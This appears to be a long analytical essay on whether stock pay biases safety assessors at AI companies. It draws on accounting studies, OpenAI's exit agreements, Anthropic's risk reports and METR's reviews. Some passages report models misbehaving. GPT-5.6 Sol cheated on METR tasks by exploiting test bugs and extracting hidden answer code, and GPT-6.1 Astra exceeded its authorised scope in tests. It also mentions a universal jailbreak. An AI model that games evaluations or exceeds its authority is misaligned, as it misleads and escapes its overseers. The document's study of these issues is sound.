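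Some evidence goes against the worry. Venkataraman Iyer surveyed internal auditors about a hypothetical company with ageing inventory, and those with profit-based pay were *more* willing to recommend reducing the inventory's value in the accounts, Journal of Accountancy reported. However, the auditors lost nothing by being strict with an imaginary company. Their employers might also reserve profit-based pay for auditors with good judgement, or for senior staff who are used to giving bad news.

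Another survey asked internal auditors about their reluctance to do extra checks when the situation called for them. Many were reluctant, but neither stock nor incentive pay made a difference. The survey used a "randomised response" method to encourage honest answers. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise tells the truth, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes was true. If 70 of 100 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 20 came from the 50 who told the truth, so the real rate is about 40%. But the coin adds a lot of noise, which could hide a moderate effect of stock.

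The experiments' results are more worrying than the surveys', perhaps because experimenters assign pay at random, whereas in the surveys employers had already chosen who received which kind. Random assignment is the better way to isolate the effect of the pay itself. But the people surveyed had lived with their pay for years, and auditors may get used to owning stock and stop thinking about it. A study could settle this by giving substantial stock to internal auditors at random and then rechecking their real audits, but nobody seems to have run one.

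### Why studies of chief executives disagree

Economists have studied chief executives much more, and their work shows how hard it is to learn the effects of equity from company records. Burns and Kedia (2006) studied large American companies that had to correct their published accounts. The more a chief executive's options stood to gain from a rise in the share price, the more likely the company was to have misreported. They found no such link for shares, restricted stock or bonuses.

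Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, found no link between chief executives' equity and misreporting. If anything, irregularities were somewhat rarer where chief executives had more equity. The researchers matched companies that were similar in every recorded respect they thought important, except the chief executive's equity, and compared them.

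An invented example shows why matching is needed. Suppose 1,000 companies are growing fast and 1,000 slowly. Fast growers misreport 10% of the time and slow growers 2% of the time, however they pay their chief executives. Large option grants go to the chief executives of 800 fast growers and 200 slow growers. Then 84 of the 1,000 companies with large grants misreport (80 fast growers and 4 slow ones), as do 36 of the 1,000 with small grants (20 fast and 16 slow). Large grants appear to more than double the rate of misreporting, even though they have no effect on it. The difference disappears if we compare fast growers only with other fast growers.

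Burns and Kedia tried to address this problem by adjusting for company characteristics with regression, which uses a formula to estimate the effect of each characteristic. If the formula is wrong, the estimates can be too, especially when few other companies resemble those with large grants. Matching avoids much of this error, but researchers can match only on what they have recorded. Matching can also hide a real effect. If options lead a chief executive to take more risks, and those risks lead to misreporting, a researcher who compares only equally risky companies will miss this effect.

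The two papers also measured different things. Armstrong and colleagues looked at equity as a whole, while Burns and Kedia found their link only for options. Options limit their holder's losses when the share price falls, as the assessor's $60 options did, so an analysis that combines options with shares could easily miss a harm that comes from options alone. Both results could therefore be right, and for AI companies the more useful question might be what kind of equity assessors hold.

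Neither result applies fully to an assessor. Holderness et al. (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, warn that findings about executives may not hold for ordinary staff. An assessor can't pressure a whole finance department as a chief executive can, but she may have more control over a single test result than a chief executive has over any one line of the accounts.

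### Do stock options keep staff quiet?

Someone who discovers fraud at her company may lose money if she reports it and the share price falls. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether this keeps ordinary employees quiet. The sample had 784 lawsuits in which shareholders accused 663 companies of false accounting between 1996 and 2011 (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). The study compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary staff with those given by other companies.

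According to Posner (2016), the misreporting companies granted staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.62% at companies that nobody had accused. Among the misreporting companies, those where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37%, while those without a whistleblower had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. Staff at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total (6.14% of the shares, against 3.47%).

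Call and colleagues conclude that companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. But the companies that misreported were already granting options on 2.17% of their shares before the misreporting began, so almost two thirds of the gap between them and the other companies may reflect the kind of companies they were, rather than an effort to keep staff quiet. Young technology companies, for example, often pay in options and have volatile share prices, and shareholders tend to sue after a price collapses. The rise to 2.49% during the misreporting, and the fall to 1.67% after it came out, are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, but a company in a scandal might cut its grants for many reasons.

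The difference in whistleblowing may have other causes. A large company usually grants options on a smaller fraction of its shares than a small one and has more employees who might notice a fraud, so it would have more whistleblowers even if options influenced nobody. Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, because they can't observe why employees spoke up or didn't. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and calls the evidence "puzzling in several respects".

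It is unclear why a dishonest manager would choose such an expensive way to keep employees quiet, since most of the options would go to people who know nothing about the fraud. Options granted at an inflated price would probably be worthless once the truth came out, so a well-informed employee might not value them much. But options could still keep people quiet even if nobody planned it. AI companies pay in equity for ordinary reasons, such as recruiting people whom their competitors also want, and their staff have the same money to lose whatever the motive.

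The timing of the equity may matter as much as the amount. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper still under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson presented 211 people with a hypothetical fraud. They varied whether the person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options currently had any value. People close to vesting were more willing to report the fraud if their options had value, while people far from vesting were less willing if theirs did.

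One explanation is that people with something to lose wanted to stop the fraud before it did more damage. But half of the participants who held options in real life said they would sell their stock, if they could, on discovering the fraud, which supports a less flattering explanation. Scheetz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which people with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle than people with restricted stock. So an AI company that makes its shares hard to sell might encourage candour, at least about problems that will come out anyway.

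False accounts tend to need larger and larger lies to support them, so a shareholder who expects to stay may prefer that fraud be exposed early. But an assessor who finds a dangerous capability in an AI model may reasonably think that no one will ever use it. The whistleblowing studies also apply only to assessors who know that a report is too favourable, not to those who sincerely believe the 10% reading.

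The law offers less compensation to a safety researcher who reports a dangerous model than to someone who reports financial fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects for securities violations. (The programme started in August 2011, so it could hardly have affected the companies that Call and colleagues studied.) An employee who shows that a model is dangerous would qualify only if the company had also broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about the danger.

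### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, which people who leave a company normally keep.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and told former employees it would not enforce them.

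The assessor with 50,000 shares would give up $1.66 million of unvested stock by leaving, whatever she said afterwards. Under terms like OpenAI's, she could also lose her vested shares, worth $2.49 million, unless she promised not to criticise the company. Losing the unvested stock might discourage her from resigning, and the threat to her vested shares would give her a financial reason not to criticise the company even after she had left, when it could no longer promote or dismiss her.

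Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth, though he kept it after OpenAI changed its policy. His refusal shows that a large sum doesn't silence everyone. We know much less about the people who signed, because the agreement would have made any who had criticisms look the same as those who had none.

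The papers are good evidence that a company can use equity to control its staff, and that staff may not find out until they leave. They contain no evidence that anyone changed the result of a safety test. Withdrawing the terms doesn't remove all of the company's power, because former employees of a private company may still need its permission to sell their shares.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees' stock doesn't start to vest until six months, so he left with none. He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

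Coxon worked on pretraining, not assessment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to compete would do in future. So he was not reporting misconduct, although the headline of the Axios interview called him a whistleblower.

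Coxon's sincerity is more credible because he gave up the stock. A person who only wanted attention could have waited until November, collected his shares and then resigned. Coxon has OpenAI equity and would gain if customers left Anthropic for OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, and he would probably lose money if governments or the companies acted on his warning. On balance he seems to have spoken against his financial interest, which is evidence that he was sincere but has little bearing on whether he was right about the danger.

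Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He kept his job and, like most of his colleagues, probably owns equity, so his case is evidence against the view that equity stops employees from saying alarming things in public.

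However, a general warning may do little to lower the value of an employee's shares. Anthropic's listing went ahead about ten weeks after Hubinger's statement, which evidently didn't put investors off. Some may even have taken it as a sign of how powerful the technology would become. A stronger test would be an employee saying publicly that a particular model due for release the following week had crossed a threshold and that the company's report was wrong.

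A few public cases also can't show how often equity keeps people quiet. Suppose five researchers resign and speak out. Outsiders couldn't tell whether only those five had concerns or whether another 15 shared them but said nothing because of their equity. To find out, they would need to know what the researchers who stayed believed, for instance from an anonymous survey that also recorded how much unvested stock each of them had.

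Resignations can also shift the balance of opinion among the researchers who remain, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers think its tests are too lenient. If 15 of those 30 resign and none of the others do, the share who think so falls from 30% to about 18%. Unvested stock gives the critics a reason to stay, and they may do more good by arguing over test results inside the company than by resigning. But it also gives them a reason to avoid arguments that might get them dismissed.

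## Is there evidence of bias in AI companies' own assessments?

AI companies have published too few assessments to measure the influence of money as medical researchers did. The companies' reports, and work by outsiders who have seen some of the underlying evidence, show fairly clearly where an assessor's opinion can decide the result. It is much harder to tell whether those opinions favour the company.

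### Where opinion enters a test

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic chose to assess whether its model could automate AI research, and treated the answer as an early sign of whether it could automate other dangerous research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, says this assumption is likely to be correct but needs an explicit argument. The danger could appear in another field first, although it makes sense for a company to look hardest at the field it knows best.

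The assessor also decides how hard to look for a dangerous capability. Suppose a model can carry out an attack, but only with the right instructions and tools, and each day of work gives her team a 10% chance of finding them. The team has a 41% chance of seeing the attack work within five days and an 88% chance within twenty. If she stops after five days, she may be able to write truthfully that her team did not observe the capability. Outside evaluators also have limited time. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and tested it on five tasks.

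Scoring can make an even bigger difference. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

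| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model taking the same tests. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, and having a standard rule makes it harder to choose a rule for the result it gives. But this rule may be too lenient for a safety assessment, because the score leaves out the hacking ability a model shows when it breaks into the testing software to find the answer.

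METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An assessor with stock in OpenAI would have had the same three figures to choose from, so the case shows how much room there is for bias, but it isn't evidence of bias.

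### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has used its employees' opinions as evidence since at least November 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a section called "Internal model use survey". Heavy users of the model reported a median speedup of 2x in their work and a mean of over 3x, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan reproduced on the forum LessWrong. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated.

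Anthropic relied more on opinion when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The most important question was whether it could do so within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had thought there was a 40% chance.

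Five of the 16 participants gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer.

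METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so if any of the other 11 respondents misread the question, their answers stayed in the count. Psychologists have found the same kind of selective checking in people who are trying to be honest.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people. Its title named the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The Risk Report then left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. Most of these flaws would make the model look less capable. That pattern suggests bias, but METR was checking an argument that the risk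 was very low, so it was more likely to notice flaws that understated the risk than ones that overstated it.

METR also thought that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion. It called the evidence in the report inadequate, but its own tests and several months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field. Anthropic had also disclosed the five worrying answers in the system card and given METR the survey questions, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, although the weaknesses in its reasoning favoured the company.

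In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's speed. The figure weighs against the view that equity makes staff understate their models' abilities. But these employees weren't deciding whether a model could be released, and people who own stock in an AI company may want to believe that its product is extraordinary.

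### The Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. The summary of this finding cites no survey, but the finding still depends on opinion, because no test score can show whether a model could replace a scientist, and somebody has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained more bluntly about the model Anthropic released in July, writing that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes".

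The wording of the doubling threshold also leaves room for judgement, though it sounds more like a measurement. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the pace of progress has doubled and AI plausibly accounts for much of the change. The phrase in the card could instead mean that AI alone must have doubled the pace, though it may simply be shorthand. Suppose progress is 2.1 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. That meets the threshold in the policy, but AI alone has made progress only 1.88 times as fast. An assessor must also decide how many months of faster progress count as "sustained".

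In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for the same staff. Opus 5.5 is an upgrade to that model, yet the phrase used for it, "far from", sounds slightly more reassuring. Anthropic probably meant nothing by the change, but readers can't tell from either phrase how far away it thinks the threshold is.

Anthropic distinguishes capabilities related to making known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) from those related to making new ones (CB-2). It treated Opus 5.5 as having only CB-1 capabilities. The model differed "only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1, and it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Experts have to decide which weaknesses are disqualifying and whether a skilled team could work around them.

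This approach makes the judgement of a new model depend partly on judgements of older ones. In June, Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than its judgements on previous models. If that judgement was slightly too lenient, later models could inherit the mistake. Modest improvements could also add up. If each of six successive models were 5% more capable than the last, the sixth would be 34% more capable than the model the company first judged.

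The thresholds also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A company should revise its thresholds as it learns more about a danger, but the revisions make it harder for outsiders to compare its conclusions from one report to the next.

### Findings that cost the company

AI companies have also reported findings they presumably did not want. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

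Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months.

These cases show that people who own stock in their company sometimes still report findings that could cost it money. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest example, because a finding that a model exceeds its authority doesn't help sell it. Investors can also take a Critical rating for cybersecurity as a sign that a model is remarkably powerful, and OpenAI began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra two days after its rating, with limits on its cyber abilities. But caution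 over GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been good business, since customers wouldn't want a model that exceeds its authority. The Indian Express noted that AI agents had been behind several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in the year.

A company with biased assessors would still report some findings that hurt its business. Suppose a company assesses ten models, of which two are obviously over a risk threshold, four are close calls and four are obviously safe. Impartial assessors would hold back the two dangerous models and two of the close calls, while biased assessors would hold back the two dangerous models and only one close call. Outsiders would then see three findings against the company's interest, which look like good evidence of honesty, and could not tell that there should have been four.

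### Harsher verdicts from outside

Comparing a company's verdict with an outsider's on the same models is more informative. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 had put that model below the threshold for automated AI research.

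METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae, METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

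This is the closest thing to a like-for-like disagreement, but timing may explain part of it. Anthropic published its Risk Report in August. METR published its review in November, after seeing data on models that finished training as late as October, and a change in a trend is easier to see with more data. The estimates of the speed-up had been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card (according to thezvi) to 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

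Anthropic and METR could also both be right. Anthropic wrote in September that its measures did not show a doubling due to AI, and METR wrote that an earlier crossing of the threshold was plausible. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Given that uncertainty, the data neither show a doubling nor rule one out, so the conclusion depends on which answer the assessor assumes by default. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. An assessor who preferred to treat a model as under the threshold until shown otherwise could reach the convenient answer without disputing the data.

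According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed despite having a very large stake in the company, but agreeing may have been easier because investors don't usually object to news that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

Outsiders have also found faults in safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general way around its restrictions, after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but that AISI could not properly test the final version. The jailbreak shows that OpenAI's own checks had missed something or that the company had left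 it unfixed. An impartial team could have made the same mistake, which is a good reason to have a second team test the safeguards.

Outsiders sometimes agree with the company. Anthropic described external testing of Opus 5.5 as consistent with its own finding on AI research. But METR had said that its work on the model was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. METR also depends on the companies for access, which could make it less critical.

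Some accounts from inside the companies describe pressure, mostly from deadlines. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet its launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. These accounts are more than two years old, and they are about priorities and deadlines rather than stock. (Managers who own stock do have a reason to set tight deadlines, however.)

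### Why the record can't isolate equity

Even if in-house assessments were shown to favour the company, we wouldn't know whether equity was the cause. Nearly all assessors own equity, so there is hardly anyone without it doing the same job at the same company to compare them with. Assessors also have other reasons to want the model released. They want to be promoted and to stay on good terms with their colleagues, and many believe that the world will be safer if their company stays ahead.

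Suppose assessors understate a risk by six percentage points, one because of their shares, two because of their careers and three because they believe in the company. A comparison with impartial outsiders would show the six-point gap but not its causes, so a critic of equity could wrongly blame the shares for all of it. Paying the assessors in cash instead would still leave a gap of five points.

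Independent assessors have their own leanings. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had changed the value of their work, its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspected that its staff were thinking of earlier findings that people's sense of how productive AI makes them differs from how productive they are. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. METR's finding is more convincing because it went against that expectation. But the expectation also means that any difference between METR's assessment and a company's reflects METR's leanings as well as the company's.

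### Studies that could

Experts who own no stock in a company could rescore the disputed runs in its old test logs as successes or failures, without seeing the model's name, the planned release date or the original scores. If the original assessors had counted 20% of those runs as dangerous successes and the experts counted 28%, the company's scoring would look lenient.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the two groups of professional auditors (29% against 21%), such a study would need each group to score about 450 separate runs, or more if many came from the same test. No company has made 450 close decisions about whole models, but it could well have that many disputed runs. The experts might recognise a model from its style, or misread a log because they didn't know the testing software. The study could also show only whether the scoring was lenient, not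 whether equity was the reason, since outsiders differ from employees in their careers and loyalties too.

A company could isolate the effect of equity by asking new recruits to volunteer for a trial in which a lottery decides whether they get part of their pay in stock or the same value in cash. Both groups would score the same logs. Because chance decides who gets the stock, the two groups should be about equally ambitious and equally attached to the company. The company might need years to recruit enough assessors, and those given cash instead of stock might still expect to do well if the company did.

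Comparing assessors who joined just before and just after a change in share price might be a quicker way to test whether equity biases their judgment. Suppose a company grants each new assessor $1 million of stock, and one month it raises the price it uses for grants from $20 to $40. Someone who joined just before the change got 50,000 shares, and someone who joined just after got 25,000. At $83 a share, the earlier hire's stock is worth $4.15 million and the later hire's about $2.08 million, although they do the same job and joined a few weeks apart. If the people with more shares consistently read ambiguous logs more favourably, it would be hard to attribute the difference to loyalty or ambition.

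Researchers could also compare the same people before and after Anthropic next lets its employees sell shares, probably in late February 2027. They could give its assessors a batch of ambiguous logs in January and a similar batch in April. Few people's careers or beliefs change much in three months, so a shift among those who had sold the most would suggest that the shares had influenced their judgments. Google DeepMind's staff could serve as a comparison group because they can usually sell vested shares whenever they like. If the proportion of logged runs rated dangerous rose from 20% to 27% among Anthropic's assessors and from 22% to 24% among DeepMind's, the opportunity to sell might account for about five percentage points of Anthropic's increase.

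But most of Anthropic's assessors would still own more than half of their shares in April, so the study could easily miss a real effect. Assessors who know the study is about their bias will probably also be more careful than usual. Scores from real assessments would avoid that problem, but the models would then differ between the two periods.

Any of these studies would need a company's cooperation. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason would not apply to a table comparing how often assessors with large and small shareholdings counted a restarted run as a success.

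## Should safety researchers be paid in cash or made to sell their stock?

If an assessor's shares might affect her judgement, her employer could pay her in cash instead of shares. Adam Scholl, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed this in 2024. He argued that almost everyone at an AI company whose job is to raise the alarm stands to lose a great deal of money by raising it. He saw cash pay as a basic precaution, worth taking whether making AI safe turns out to be hard or easy.

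Some people who replied wanted to go further and end equity pay for all technical and policy staff. Others asked where the money would come from, or who would count as an evaluator. The most useful reply came from a supporter of cash pay who gave the best objection they knew. They argued that a warning means more from someone who loses money by giving it, and that colleagues are more likely to listen to an evaluator who also holds equity. This person would have paid evaluators in equity like everyone else if they had been certain that every evaluator was an incorruptible altruist, but they preferred cash because they weren't.

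### Joe Carlsmith's equity

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic helping to specify how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave, or see the stock lose its value. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking the stock at all.

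Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity "would indeed go far" towards removing it. But he said he wouldn't turn down so much money casually. It would give him security and let him donate, fund his own projects, support his family, and perhaps raise children. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up later if he changed his mind.

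His answer is more candid than most because he didn't claim to be immune. In the same post, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic might well play an important part in such a disaster. The prospect of equity didn't stop him from saying so. But he wrote the post before he started the job, so it is weak evidence of how several years of vesting affect someone's opinions.

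### Is a costly warning more credible?

If an assessor reports that a model is dangerous and loses $207,500 as a result, her colleagues have good reason to believe she means it. Cash pay would remove that reason. However, owning stock also makes assessors less likely to give such warnings.

Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The figures below are invented and assume that equity makes an assessor slower to raise the alarm about any model.

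| | Assessors with equity | Assessors on cash pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about the 20 dangerous models | 12 | 16 |
| Alarms about the 80 safe models | 2 | 8 |
| Proportion of alarms that are right | 86% | 67% |
| Proportion of cleared models that are dangerous | 9% | 5% |

The company has more reason to trust an assessor with equity when she raises an alarm, but less reason when she clears a model. Assessors paid in cash catch four more of the dangerous models but raise six more false alarms. That looks like a good trade, because the company can run more tests after a false alarm, whereas nobody will look again at a dangerous model that an assessor has cleared. The trade would look worse if false alarms became so common that managers stopped taking any alarm seriously.

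Whether owning stock makes an assessor more convincing also depends on the audience. In the discussion below Carlsmith's post, one participant thought that outsiders can't easily tell what is good for an AI company's business. Many of them believe that companies warn about human extinction to make the product sound powerful, so they would find a speaker with no stock more convincing. Inside the company, an assessor who says she will lose money along with everyone else might well win people over.

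A safety researcher paid only in cash still risks her job and her friendships when she gives a warning that delays a release. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over its approach to safety, and an employee paid entirely in cash could have made the same sacrifice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), his message prompted a debate across the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for a slowdown.

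### Colleagues, donations and recruitment

The supporter of cash pay who set out the objections also worried about loyalty. If a company pays evaluators differently, their colleagues may see them as a rival group and be less willing to accept a decision that costs everyone money. Another participant answered that the company should decide in advance what to do about each finding, so that its response doesn't depend on how loyal an evaluator seems. In this participant's view, a procedure that relies on loyalty is already broken. The supporter agreed, but didn't expect AI companies to have procedures that good.

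Engineers might plausibly trust an assessor less if she has no stock, but nobody seems to have tested this. An assessor whom everyone regards as one of the team may also find it harder to disappoint them. A company that pays its assessors in cash can still keep them in the same building as their colleagues and include them in meetings. It doesn't have to tell most of those colleagues how it pays the assessors, although then it couldn't use their lack of stock to reassure anyone.

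The argument for keeping stock in order to donate it is better than it may sound, at least for researchers who would give most of the money away. A purely altruistic researcher already wants the company to succeed because of what her colleagues will donate, so refusing the stock would make her only slightly more impartial and would cost a charity perhaps several million dollars.

Few people have purely altruistic motives, though, and Carlsmith said that he didn't. Outsiders also can't tell which assessors do. A company could avoid most of the loss by paying its assessors in cash and letting them donate it. The charities would miss any later rise in the stock (and the company's matching shares, unless it matched cash too), but they would avoid any fall.

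Carlsmith's reply is helpful on recruitment because he separates four proposals that people tend to conflate. A company could pay nobody in equity, pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value as everyone else, pay safety staff less, or change nothing while outsiders pressed individual safety researchers to turn down most of their pay. He worried that lower pay would push strong researchers, especially those who care somewhat about safety but also about money, into work on making models more capable.

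This is a good objection to paying safety staff less, or pressing them to refuse equity with nothing in return. Scholl proposed cash instead of equity, so the objection applies to his proposal only if researchers prefer a dollar of stock to a dollar of cash. They might have recently. IBTimes UK reported that in April 2026 Anthropic arranged for staff and other shareholders to sell shares at about $25.91 each. A researcher who received $600,000 of stock at that price would have had $1.92 million of it at the November listing price of $83, compared with $600,000 plus interest if paid in cash.

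The two offers were worth about the same in April, however, and the stock could have fallen. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but closer to $1 trillion by 28 November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Some recruits would be glad to avoid that risk. Others join because they expect the company to do better than investors think, and they would see cash of equal value as a pay cut.

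Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. This is a sensible way to find out how much candidates care about the stock, but they can guess which answer the company would like. Anthropic would learn more by offering them a choice between stock and cash of equal value.

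The remaining defence of equity pay is that friends, status and office culture bias people far more than stock does. Carlsmith made the related point that someone on a cash salary may also avoid making trouble. But these other influences are an odd reason to let researchers keep their stock, since stock is easier to remove than friends or office culture. One reply to Carlsmith concluded that a safety researcher should refuse equity and also plan how to handle her colleagues' influence.

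### What cash pay would cost

In the 2024 discussion, one participant estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level researchers and engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At the top of that range, the equity would be worth about $600,000 a year, so replacing it with cash for 100 assessors would cost a company about $60 million a year.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, $60 million is just under 0.1% of a year's revenue, or less than eight hours' worth.

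Equity awards may now be larger. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic expected to record $23.7 billion of costs for restricted stock units over the coming years, on top of $2.9 billion for work that staff had already done. The total divided among 5,300 employees is about $5 million each, or $1.25 million a year over the usual four years of vesting. Replacing that with cash for 100 assessors would cost $125 million a year, which is only about sixteen hours' revenue. Senior staff receive more than average, and a company might have to offer extra cash to anyone who expects the stock to rise, but even three times the cost would be affordable.

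The change would also have little effect on the company's reported profit, because stock pay already counts as an expense. It would use up cash, which is the usual reason young companies pay in stock. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so its spare cash is limited, but $15 million a quarter is small compared with that loss. A start-up with 30 staff and no revenue would have a much stronger reason to pay in stock.

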